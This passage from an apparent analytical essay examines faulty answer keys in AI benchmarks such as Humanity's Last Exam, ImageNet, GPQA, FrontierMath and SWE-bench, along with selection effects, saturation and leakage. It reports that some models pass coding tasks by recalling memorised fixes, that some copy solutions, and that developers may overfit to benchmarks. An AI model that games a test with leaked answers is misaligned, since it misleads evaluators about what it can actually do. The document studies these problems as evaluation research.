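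The odds that a key is wrong start at 1 to 19. Filtering with the first set of models multiplies them by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, which gives 1 to 4. Filtering with the second multiplies them by 19, which gives even odds. As *g* approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit. A perfect model would fail only the questions with wrong keys, so an exam made from its failures would consist entirely of those questions.

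Review after the screen can reverse some of this increase in the error rate. If reviewers catch four in five of the bad keys without discarding any good ones, the first exam has 190 good questions and 9.5 bad ones, which brings its error rate back to about 5%. The second exam, with the same reviewers, still has an error rate of 17%. So as models improve, writers who use this kind of screen need better reviewers to keep the error rate from rising.

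HLE's numbers fit this explanation. If 15.4% of the 13,000 questions that passed the screen had wrong keys, that would be about 2,000 questions, or only 3% of the 70,000 attempts, which an ordinary rate of human error would explain. This calculation is rough because contributors could submit several versions of a question, and the 15.4% refers to the exam after review. The screen also affected how people wrote, and prizes went to questions that passed it. A contributor with a mistaken answer could pass on the first try, while one with a correct answer might have to keep making the question harder.

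### The same effect in photographs

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on images, where a person can usually check a label by looking. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs with one original label each, and other researchers later had annotators draw a box around every noticeable object in each photograph. Guo counts an original label as wrong if the annotators found no object matching it, which makes 11.1% of the labels wrong. Guo then applied progressively stricter screens, keeping only the images that all the chosen classifiers got wrong.

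| Classifiers that must fail | Images kept | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.1% |
| One | about 25% | 28% |
| Four | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| All 66 | 3.8% | 61% |

Each time the share of surviving images halves, the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4. Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, only 11% were hard in the way a benchmark designer would want, with a correct label and a single labelled object. Many of the others had a correct label but showed several objects.

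These results support the derivation, except that fewer wrong labels survived than the 95% assumed in the example above. Guo's figures imply that about 21% of the wrong labels survived the strictest screen, compared with 1.6% of the correct ones. Multiplying the original odds by the ratio of these two rates gives the observed 61%. Classifiers matched wrong labels more often than the example assumed, probably because they learned from ImageNet labels with similar mistakes. There were also 66 classifiers, which gave many chances for one to match. A short-answer exam should be closer to the example, since two people rarely arrive at the same wrong number by accident.

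The effect isn't inevitable. ImageNet-A is a benchmark of photographs that an older classifier got wrong, and one annotator who relabelled a sample of it found errors in 10%, no more than in ImageNet itself. It probably helped that its makers let the classifier choose among only 200 categories, which removed many images without singling out the mislabelled ones, and that people then picked out clear pictures of single objects. But ImageNet-Hard's makers removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, and 32% of the images it took from ImageNet still have no correct label.

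Fixing the labels changed the rankings only slightly. When Guo rescored the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard using only the objects that people had found in the images, the best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, and none of the top ten models moved by more than two places. This agrees with the formula for an imperfect key, in which a noisy key can still rank models correctly. The apparent difficulty of screened images is less reliable than the rankings. A separate group of models scored 22% on images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong, but 44% on those with verified labels.

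The exact figures need independent confirmation because Guo has not released the code and data yet, and AI coding agents ran the experiments under Guo's direction. The direction of the effect is hard to doubt, since it follows arithmetically whenever models match correct labels more often than wrong ones.

### When the models know better than the key

Word-sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence, for example whether "bank" means the side of a river or a financial institution. A system picks from the senses listed in a dictionary. For years the best systems scored between 79% and 83% on the standard English test, and researchers assumed the systems were at fault.

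*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman et al., 2026) corrected a newer version of that test. A panel of models flagged suspicious items, three lexicographers reviewed them independently, and a label changed only if two of the three agreed. This changed 211 labels and removed 56 questions that had no answer. On the corrected test, the best model scores 95.6%, and the leading models from three companies are too close to separate statistically.

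Because models chose which items to review, any error they shared with the old key would probably have gone unnoticed. A second experiment avoids most of that problem. Philippov and colleagues had leading models relabel a large collection of text that people had labelled for training. They then retrained three older systems on the new labels, changing nothing else. All three improved by several points on tests that had not been relabelled. If the models' labels had been worse than the human ones, the older systems should have got worse.

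Better labels don't settle every item. On the hard ones, the lexicographers' agreement had a Fleiss kappa of 0.537, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Dictionaries sometimes split a word into senses so similar that professionals can't reliably tell them apart. Merging those senses raised both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy. The best model was still below the experts on fine distinctions but within the range of their agreement with one another on coarser ones, so part of what had looked like a limit on models came from badly defined questions.

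Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for bad keys without asking people first. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. Land and Bikel use a version in which the probability that a model matches the key is

P = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

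In this formula, *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. *c* is the chance of matching the key by guessing, and *d* is the chance that an extremely strong model matches it. For a good question, even a hard one, *d* should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models tend to match it less often. Land and Bikel therefore fit the formula to each question twice, once with *d* set to 1 and once with *d* set to 0, and flag the question if setting *d* to 0 gives the better fit.

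Applied to the answers of 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, the method flagged 874 items. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys. Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%.

Some of the errors are obvious on inspection. In one benchmark, the preferred answer to a question about Japanese business etiquette claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Another benchmark's key ranks a short solution for an angle in a triangle above one with numbered steps, although neither is clearly better. Other errors were copied from older benchmarks.

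The 95% figure is less independent than it sounds, because Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to combine several strong models' judgments about which keys were wrong. If strong models share a misconception, the method will flag a correct key and the check will confirm the mistake. That matters little for school arithmetic, which anyone can verify, but a lot for expert questions. The method also relies on strong and weak models behaving differently, so it can't do much with questions that every model fails, and HLE had many of these when it came out.

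Wrong keys can help detect leakage or overfitting, because a model is unlikely to agree with them unless it has been exposed to them or learned the same bias. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the detected errors, while similar models agreed with 38%. They suspect leakage or overfitting to the benchmark, though the answers alone can't show which.

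### Proving that a model beats its labellers

When a model disagrees with the answer key, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which is more accurate overall. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) found a way to compare a model with the average labeller without knowing the correct answers, provided several people label each item.

Their argument starts with a limit on how good the labellers can be. Suppose two people are each right with probability *p*, independently. Both are right with probability *p*², and they agree whenever both are right, so they must agree at least *p*² of the time. Turning this around,

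*p* ≤ √(rate of agreement)

If two labellers agree on 81% of the items, their accuracy is at most 90%. It might be much lower, since people can agree on a wrong answer. For a larger group, the average agreement between pairs limits the average accuracy in the same way. The limit also holds if the labellers tend to be right on the same items, because that only raises their agreement.

Xu and colleagues then derive a minimum for the model's accuracy by comparing its answers with the key, which is usually the majority label. They assume that where the key is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct answer as to repeat the key's mistake. The model's correct answers on those items then offset the mistakes it shares with the key, so its true accuracy is at least as high as its score. With two possible answers, this means the model gets at least half of the mislabelled items right,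 which is exactly the condition under which an imperfect key does not inflate a score.

If the lower bound on a model's accuracy is higher than the upper bound on the average labeller's, the model is better than the average labeller. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, five people labelled each of 10,000 items. Their rate of agreement implies that the average labeller was at most 87.9% accurate, or 90.4% on a more cautious calculation. A 2020 model called SemBERT matched the majority label 91.9% of the time, and Xu and colleagues calculated more than 99.9% confidence that it beats the average labeller. For a model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, the confidence was only 62%, partly because that test had 1,821 items. No model passed on a five-category version of the film test.

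The proof's weak point is its assumption about shared mistakes. If a model trained on people's labels repeats most of their errors, the proof fails. Xu and colleagues tested the assumption with 100 artificial images in which people and models had to find the most common colour or shape, so the right answer was certain. The assumption held for those images. They recommend getting a small number of certain answers to check it wherever possible.

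Even a valid certificate applies only to the average labeller. Getting one would be hard for an exam like HLE, because most questions have one author and reviewers who were not expected to work out the answer themselves.

### GPQA, where models outscore the specialists

GPQA, short for "graduate-level Google-proof Q&A", raises the problem directly, since leading models score 85–88% on its Diamond set and specialists only about 70%.

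If the key is much more accurate than a typical specialist, specialists are poor at finding its errors. Suppose that each question has four options, 95% of the keyed answers are correct, and a specialist gets 70% of the questions right, with errors independent of the key's. The specialist will disagree with the key on about 33% of the questions, and the key will be wrong in about one in seven of those cases. A model that is right 88% of the time, under the same assumptions, will disagree with the key on about 16% of the questions, and the key will be wrong in about three in ten of those. Because the key is about twice as likely to be wrong when the model disagrees with it, anyone auditing the key should start with the model's disagreements.

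That makes it harder to know when the audit has succeeded. An auditor who accepts the model's objections without checking them will produce a key that favours the model, and a typical specialist working alone isn't reliable enough to check them. Judging GPQA items requires expertise in each subject, so Land and Bikel treated every key as correct when they measured their method's accuracy. Several specialists could address this by reviewing the disputed questions together, with both the model's reasoning and the original author's solution. Following an argument is usually easier than finding it, and there are far fewer disputed questions than questions in total. This should work until the arguments become too hard for the specialists to follow.

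### An exam of easy questions

Questions that are easy for people can also expose faults in a strong model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, collects tasks that most people can do without special knowledge. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

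The test has 544 prompts, in groups of four variations on one task. Kelly and colleagues gave them to 18 models and repeated the questions to see whether the answers were consistent. The five best models get 96–98% of single attempts right. They score 100% on the lenient measure, which allows several tries, but average 85.8% on the strict measure, which requires them to succeed on every attempt at every variation. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranges from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

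Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But the drop matters to anyone who wants to use a model without checking its work, and an ordinary score doesn't show it. Visual tasks account for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helps much less with visual tasks than with text.

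Kelly and colleagues also screened their questions, keeping a task only if at least one of five models made at least one mistake in four attempts. The selection effect therefore applies here too. It should do much less damage, because a single mistake is enough to keep a good question and anyone can spot a wrong key by counting the mugs. The perfect scores on the lenient measure suggest that few wrong keys remain, because a model would rarely match a wrong key even with several tries.

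People writing the key for questions like these need to be reliable on the specific task, but they don't need to match the model's overall ability. A model that can solve research problems may still miscount mugs. Kelly and colleagues have published only about a fifth of the prompts, which should also limit leakage. Such a test can't compare two models on work that is difficult for people, and with single-attempt scores already at 96–98%, it can measure little except consistency.

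## FrontierMath, a mostly private test exhausted in fourteen months

Comparing strong models on work that people find hard requires hard questions with known answers. Mathematics seems the best place to find them, because weeks of research can end in a single number that a program can check. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built the FrontierMath benchmark from such problems and kept nearly all of them unpublished. Models still exhausted its hardest part in fourteen months. Three months before they did, Epoch announced that, with the help of AI, it had found errors in 42% of the problems.

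### Hard problems with answers a program can check

Epoch developed the problems with more than 60 mathematicians, including professors, Fields medallists and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), each problem had to be new and unpublished. Its answer had to be a large number or a complicated object such as a matrix, so that a model guessing without doing the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of being right. One sample problem asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. Other mathematicians checked every problem for mistakes, ambiguity and difficulty.

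According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model can reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise. Nobody grades the reasoning, so a model can earn the point with an incomplete argument.

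Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes four tiers of problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Epoch added Tier 4 in 2025 with 50 problems, some of which can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Of the original 350 problems in all four tiers, Epoch published only 12.

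Even the lower tiers are hard for talented people. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, cites a competition at MIT in which about 40 strong undergraduates and experts worked in teams on 23 problems from Tiers 1 to 3. The teams solved 19% on average. When the benchmark came out in November 2024, none of the six leading models that Epoch tested solved more than 2%.

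### From 5% to 97.6%

| System | Date | Tier 4 score | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | July 2025 | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | late 2025 | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | January 2026 | 31% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | early 2026 | 38% | original |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | May 2026 | 48% | original |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 88% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected |

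The first and last scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and the score for Google's system comes from Digital Applied. The others are Epoch's own. Google's system ran without the limits on computing power that applied to the other models, so its 48% is not strictly comparable.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last score, 97.6%, to 98%. The score is presumably 40 out of 41, because two of the 43 corrected problems are public and Epoch normally scores models on the private ones. Astra then solved the only problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer separate the best models.

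Much of the jump from 48% to 88% in a month, the fastest rise in the table, came from the change of problems.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

Epoch had expected far fewer errors. When reviewers rechecked a random sample in 2024, about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting. In October 2025, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. Three months later, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* attributes one to the program that checked the answers and the other to the problem's wording.

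In May 2026 Epoch announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. It promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. On 12 June it released a corrected version that changed 135 of the original 350 problems and dropped 12, for a total of 147, or 42%. Tier 4 accounted for 12 of the changed problems and seven of the dropped ones.

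Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls these errors small but critical. If a problem's author drops a factor of two in a long derivation, the stored answer is wrong.

After the correction, the models' rankings stayed similar but all their scores rose. Digital Applied reports that on Tier 4, GPT-5.5 went from about 35% to 72.5% and Google's system from 48% to about 76%. Some of these figures come from a secondary leaderboard, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives GPT-5.5 about 75%, but by either figure its score roughly doubled.

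Because 38% of the problems in the original Tier 4 had faults, even a perfect mathematician would have scored little more than 60%. In May 2026 Google's system appeared able to solve about half of the problems, but it could probably already solve about three quarters.

The errors also change the meaning of an earlier experiment. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) counted how many problems in Tiers 1 to 3 any model had ever solved. GPT-5 solved 29% in a single run and 46% at least once in 32 runs. Across all the runs Epoch had collected, at least one model had solved 165 of the 290 private problems, or 57%. Epoch then picked ten of the unsolved problems and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each, but it solved none. Allowing 10% for errors, Epoch estimated that about 20% of the problems were out of reach for the models of the time.

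Epoch later found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, close to the 125 that no model had solved. The two sets need not be the same, since a model can sometimes match a faulty key. But a wrong key could easily explain why a strong model failed a problem more than 100 times in a row, and the same selection effect put many wrong answers into Humanity's Last Exam. For many of the problems that seemed too hard for models in 2025, a correct answer would probably have been marked wrong.

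### When models help to correct the key

In its notice about the review, Epoch does not name the models it used. Letting any model help correct an exam that it or its successors will take is an obvious concern.

A model may overlook an author's error because it makes the same mistake. This should be rare on FrontierMath, because two faulty derivations seldom end in the same twelve-digit number unless both make the same tempting mistake.

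As with GPQA, reviewers may also accept a bad correction because they can't find the flaw in the model's argument. If this happened with three of the 12 problems that Epoch changed in Tier 4, those three would account for about seven percentage points of a Tier 4 score, which is most of the gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

By a rough check, fixing the answer key is enough to explain why Google's system rose from 48% on the original Tier 4 to 76% on the corrected set. The system solved 23 of the 48 private problems in the original set, and between 29 and 31 of the 48 had no known error. If all 23 were among those, it had already solved 74–79% of the sound problems.

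The same calculation does not fully explain GPT-5.5's higher score on the corrected set. It solved 17 problems on the original set, or at most 59% of the sound ones, but scored 72.5% on the corrected set. To reach that score with the same 17, it would have had to solve all 12 corrected problems. Chance could explain much of the difference, since the standard error is about seven points, and the two runs may have used different settings. But an answer key that favours the models would produce the same pattern. Separate scores for the corrected and unchanged problems would help distinguish these explanations.

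Saturation doesn't depend on the corrections. If GPT-6 Astra missed only one private problem, it matched the mathematicians' original answers on all but at most one of the roughly 30 problems that Epoch left unchanged. When a person and a model independently arrive at the same unguessable number, both are almost certainly right. This is an advantage over exams with short or multiple-choice answers, where agreement is much weaker evidence.

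The argument fails if the model had already seen the answers, and OpenAI, which made Astra, has had access to many of them.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the first 300 problems, which it commissioned. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and got it only just before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI then reported that o3 had scored roughly 25%, when no other model had passed 2%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that an AI company was paying for the problems or would see their solutions.

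Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its communication with contributors should have been more systematic and transparent. Epoch says in its defence that it is free to test any model and publish the results, and that it would withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. OpenAI would still see the questions. Digital Applied writes that OpenAI also agreed verbally not to train on the benchmark. Even if OpenAI kept that promise, its developers could overfit by checking which version of a model does best on the problems.

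Suspicion grew in April 2025, when Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got a score of about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and that the benchmark had changed since. Epoch adds that OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better system for running the model. OpenAI's score also came from a different set of 180 problems. The gap is therefore poor evidence of cheating, but it shows that a score means little without these details.

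The withheld problems are a more direct test, because OpenAI's models should do worse on them if they owed their scores to leaked answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports what OpenAI had access to as of early 2026. In Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI had all 290 private questions and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems, with solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20.

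| Model | Tier | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

In Tier 4, both models did better on the withheld problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found no evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro had overfit. But the two groups of problems may differ in difficulty or in how many faulty answer keys they had, so the comparison can't rule out overfitting.

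The comparison in Tiers 1 to 3 is fairer because Epoch chose at random which solutions to withhold. The gap there is in the direction leakage would produce, but Epoch reports that it isn't statistically significant. With only 53 withheld solutions, only a gap of about 15 points or more would be significant, so a modest benefit from leaked answers could easily go unnoticed.

Leakage on that scale couldn't explain the saturation of Tier 4. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, although Anthropic doesn't share OpenAI's exclusive access. Epoch dropped only seven Tier 4 problems in June, so at least 13 of the 20 it had kept from OpenAI should remain, and Astra can have missed at most one of them. As a smaller piece of evidence, GPT-5.2 Pro solved the mathematician Joel Hass's problem and then a harder version that he suggested afterward.

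A private problem can be easier than its author believes if someone has already published a way to solve it. The answer to one Tier 4 problem hadn't leaked, but GPT-5.4 Pro appears to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch allows models to look up papers, and the problem's author had not known about this one.

### Do private tests last longer?

FrontierMath is only one benchmark. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, looked for saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. The researchers started from 190 tests in 61 reports by major AI developers, added widely cited ones, and kept those with clear scoring and enough recent results. A team of 23 researchers then recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties.

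They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. Matching human performance isn't enough, because models that all beat people may still differ from one another. To measure how tightly the best models cluster, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best score *s*₅ and calculate

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/SE and saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

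SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is 1 if the scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows larger than chance would explain. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which counts as highly saturated.

That count depends heavily on a choice in the formula. A standard error normally shrinks as the number of questions, *n*, grows, but Akhtar and colleagues replace *n* with its square root so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose a test has 400 questions, and its first and fifth models score 95% and 91%. Their version treats the 400 questions as 20 and gives a high index of 0.78. The ordinary formula gives 0.007, which falls in the lowest of their five categories. When they switched to the ordinary formula, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the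 benchmarks stayed in the same category. So the study is better evidence about which benchmarks saturate than about how many have saturated.

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of highly saturated benchmarks was 43% among those less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, although this trend alone was not statistically significant. Tests with more questions were less saturated, as expected, since they can detect smaller differences. FrontierMath's Tier 4 has so few questions that even the difference of nearly ten points between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra is only about 1.7 standard errors by the ordinary formula, short of the usual threshold for significance.

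Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. If leaked questions were the main cause of saturation, the private benchmarks should have been much less saturated. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything but a huge difference. FrontierMath is a well-documented case that also suggests leaks are not the main cause.

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers keep optimising for a familiar kind of test even when they can't see the questions. This would make older tests more saturated even if no questions had leaked. But the same pattern would appear if models were getting better at the tasks, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't distinguish the two explanations. For FrontierMath the distinction is hard to draw even in principle, because a developer who trains a model on thousands of new research-level problems is both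 preparing it for the test and teaching it mathematics.

Privacy is still useful, because it makes a high score more believable. It just can't keep a test difficult.

### The case for a golden age

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said on an Epoch AI podcast about whether AI benchmarks are doomed that "we're living through a golden age of benchmarking". There was little for benchmarks to measure in weak models, but today's models can do far more, so people can learn more from each test. He argues that benchmarks may answer a shrinking share of the questions people have about AI, but that the total amount people learn from them is growing.

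Burnham thinks a test can be useful even if models have saturated it by the day it comes out, because it can replace a vague impression of progress with a number. He also thinks people have overreacted to the recent run of saturated tests. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out in late 2023 and by his account lasted about two years, through the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. It took more effort to create than most benchmarks because experts tested one another's questions.

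Harder tests cost more, and some now cost millions of dollars. Burnham suggests comparing that cost with AI companies' revenue, and his colleague Tom Adamczewski expects the value of good tests to rise along with their cost. To save time, Burnham proposes that test developers release a few hard questions first and drop the idea if models already solve them.

Adamczewski is more cautious. In 2020, he would have expected AI that could answer questions like GPQA's to affect the economy much more than it had by the time models got half of them right. He suspects that long, messy real-world tasks may be inherently hard to turn into benchmarks. Burnham replies that people expect too much of benchmarks. A model that solves one can do tasks like the ones in it, and he thinks inferring more is risky. By that standard, FrontierMath now shows that models can solve self-contained research problems with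 a definite answer, but not that they can do a mathematician's job.

Adamczewski has also tried to build a test whose difficulty can keep rising. In MirrorCode, a model receives the documentation of an existing program and a copy that it can run but not read, and must write a program that behaves identically. The original program supplies the right outputs, so nobody has to write an answer key. The tasks range from tiny utilities to enormous software projects, and models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark came out.

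Much of this is a good answer to the concern that hard benchmarks are becoming too expensive, but a weaker answer to the worry about labellers. Epoch had money, expert authors and peer review, and still needed AI to help find most of the errors. Adamczewski guesses that AI also makes building benchmarks roughly twice as fast, but he and Burnham find that models are still poor at choosing tasks. Epoch has also begun testing models on problems that have no answer key, such as the 68 open conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

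## SWE-bench, leaked answers and scores raised without ability

Epoch kept nearly all of FrontierMath private, but SWE-bench takes its tasks from public software projects, where anyone can read the solutions. For years, AI companies reported SWE-bench scores with each major model release as evidence that the model could fix real software. Those scores rose partly because models improved and partly because answers leaked, and it is difficult to separate the two effects.

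### From a bug report to a test item

Programmers who find a bug in a project on GitHub, a website that hosts code, describe it in an *issue*. Someone then writes a fix and submits it as a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers can merge into the code. Careful contributors also add tests, short programs that check whether the bug is gone.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into a benchmark called *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 items.

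For each item, the model receives the issue text and the whole codebase, usually thousands of files, as it was before the fix. It doesn't see the tests. After it submits an edit, a program runs the tests for the fault and a median of 51 others that check whether the rest of the software still works. The model earns credit for the item only if every test passes.

The tests act as the answer key, so a model can pass with a fix that looks nothing like the original. But contributors wrote these tests to check their own fixes, and a test written for one fix can reject another that works just as well. This makes software repair a weaker example of a verifiable task than it seems, even though running the tests takes no skill.

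Leakage is likely because AI companies train models on public code. A model may have read a later version of the project that includes the fix, or the discussion that led to it. Jimenez and colleagues checked for this by comparing results on pull requests from before 2023 with results on later ones. When told which files to edit, Claude 2 solved 4.9% of the older items and 4.2% of the newer ones. They found this encouraging, but with so few successes the comparison could only have detected a very large effect.

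### Tests that reject correct repairs

Many of the original problems were unfair because their descriptions were too vague or their tests too specific. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how OpenAI had three professional developers independently review each of 1,699 problems in 2024 and kept 500 that the reviewers judged sound. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard version.

Progress had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the 138 problems had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible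 to solve.

The tests for 35.5% of the audited problems required details that a correct fix didn't need. In one problem, the model had to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a correct solution that named the function differently would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. One pull request had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

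The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. It chose ones that a strong model often failed, and this kind of selection concentrates faulty items, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam. The audit found 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no honest solution could pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best models already scored 80.9%, leaving hardly any room to measure improvement.

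Some models also passed tests they shouldn't have been able to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the project the task came from, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. These 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months.

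OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task, with up to 15 turns to elicit memorized details. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task given only the task's ID. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

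OpenAI was auditing a test that ranks its products against its competitors'. It chose which problems to review and published a few examples rather than all the evidence. However, it had helped create the benchmark it was criticising. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### A harder version with the same faults

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had tried to prevent both problems in *SWE-Bench Pro*. To prevent leakage, they used public projects with copyleft licences, which generally require people who distribute modified versions of the code to share them on the same terms. They expected this to discourage companies from training commercial models on the code. They also bought private code from startups. Of the 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 276 use the startups' code, and 858 are held back to detect overfitting.

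To avoid unfair tests, SWE-bench Pro rewrites the issues, lists the requirements that the tests enforce, and names any functions they expect. Its tasks are also larger, with original fixes that average 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines across fewer than two files in the first SWE-bench.

GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the startups' tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Leakage would produce this gap, but so would harder tasks, and Deng and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of commercial codebases.

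In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise may have come from better testing conditions, since Deng and colleagues' own results for 2025 models reach 43.6%, far above OpenAI's starting figure. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an Epoch AI analysis in which changing only the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, moved scores on Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Before ranking models, the Center for AI Safety therefore checked its own set-up by reproducing OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

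OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks, starting with an automated filter that examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts and flagged 286 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, and this review found 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

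The true figure could be higher, because the closer reviews covered only flagged tasks, or lower, because reviewers who see only suspicious tasks may become too quick to find faults. Including some unflagged tasks in those reviews would have tested both possibilities.

Some faulty tests don't lower scores because they are so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. The agent review found this to be the main problem in 4.1% of the public tasks, and the engineers found it to be the main problem in 9.4%. Another 23–25% of the tasks have faults that mostly make good solutions fail, so an honest, perfect programmer would score about 75–77%. The best model scored 80.3%. Either OpenAI counted some solvable tasks as broken, or models were guessing unstated details or already knew them.

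In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an individual programmer who audited the whole set had already judged 15–24% of tasks unsolvable, close to the 23–25% from OpenAI's reviews. The programmer also describes reporting this to the benchmark's maintainers and getting no reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had also dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions. A revised version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), came out in October.

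### How answers reach a model

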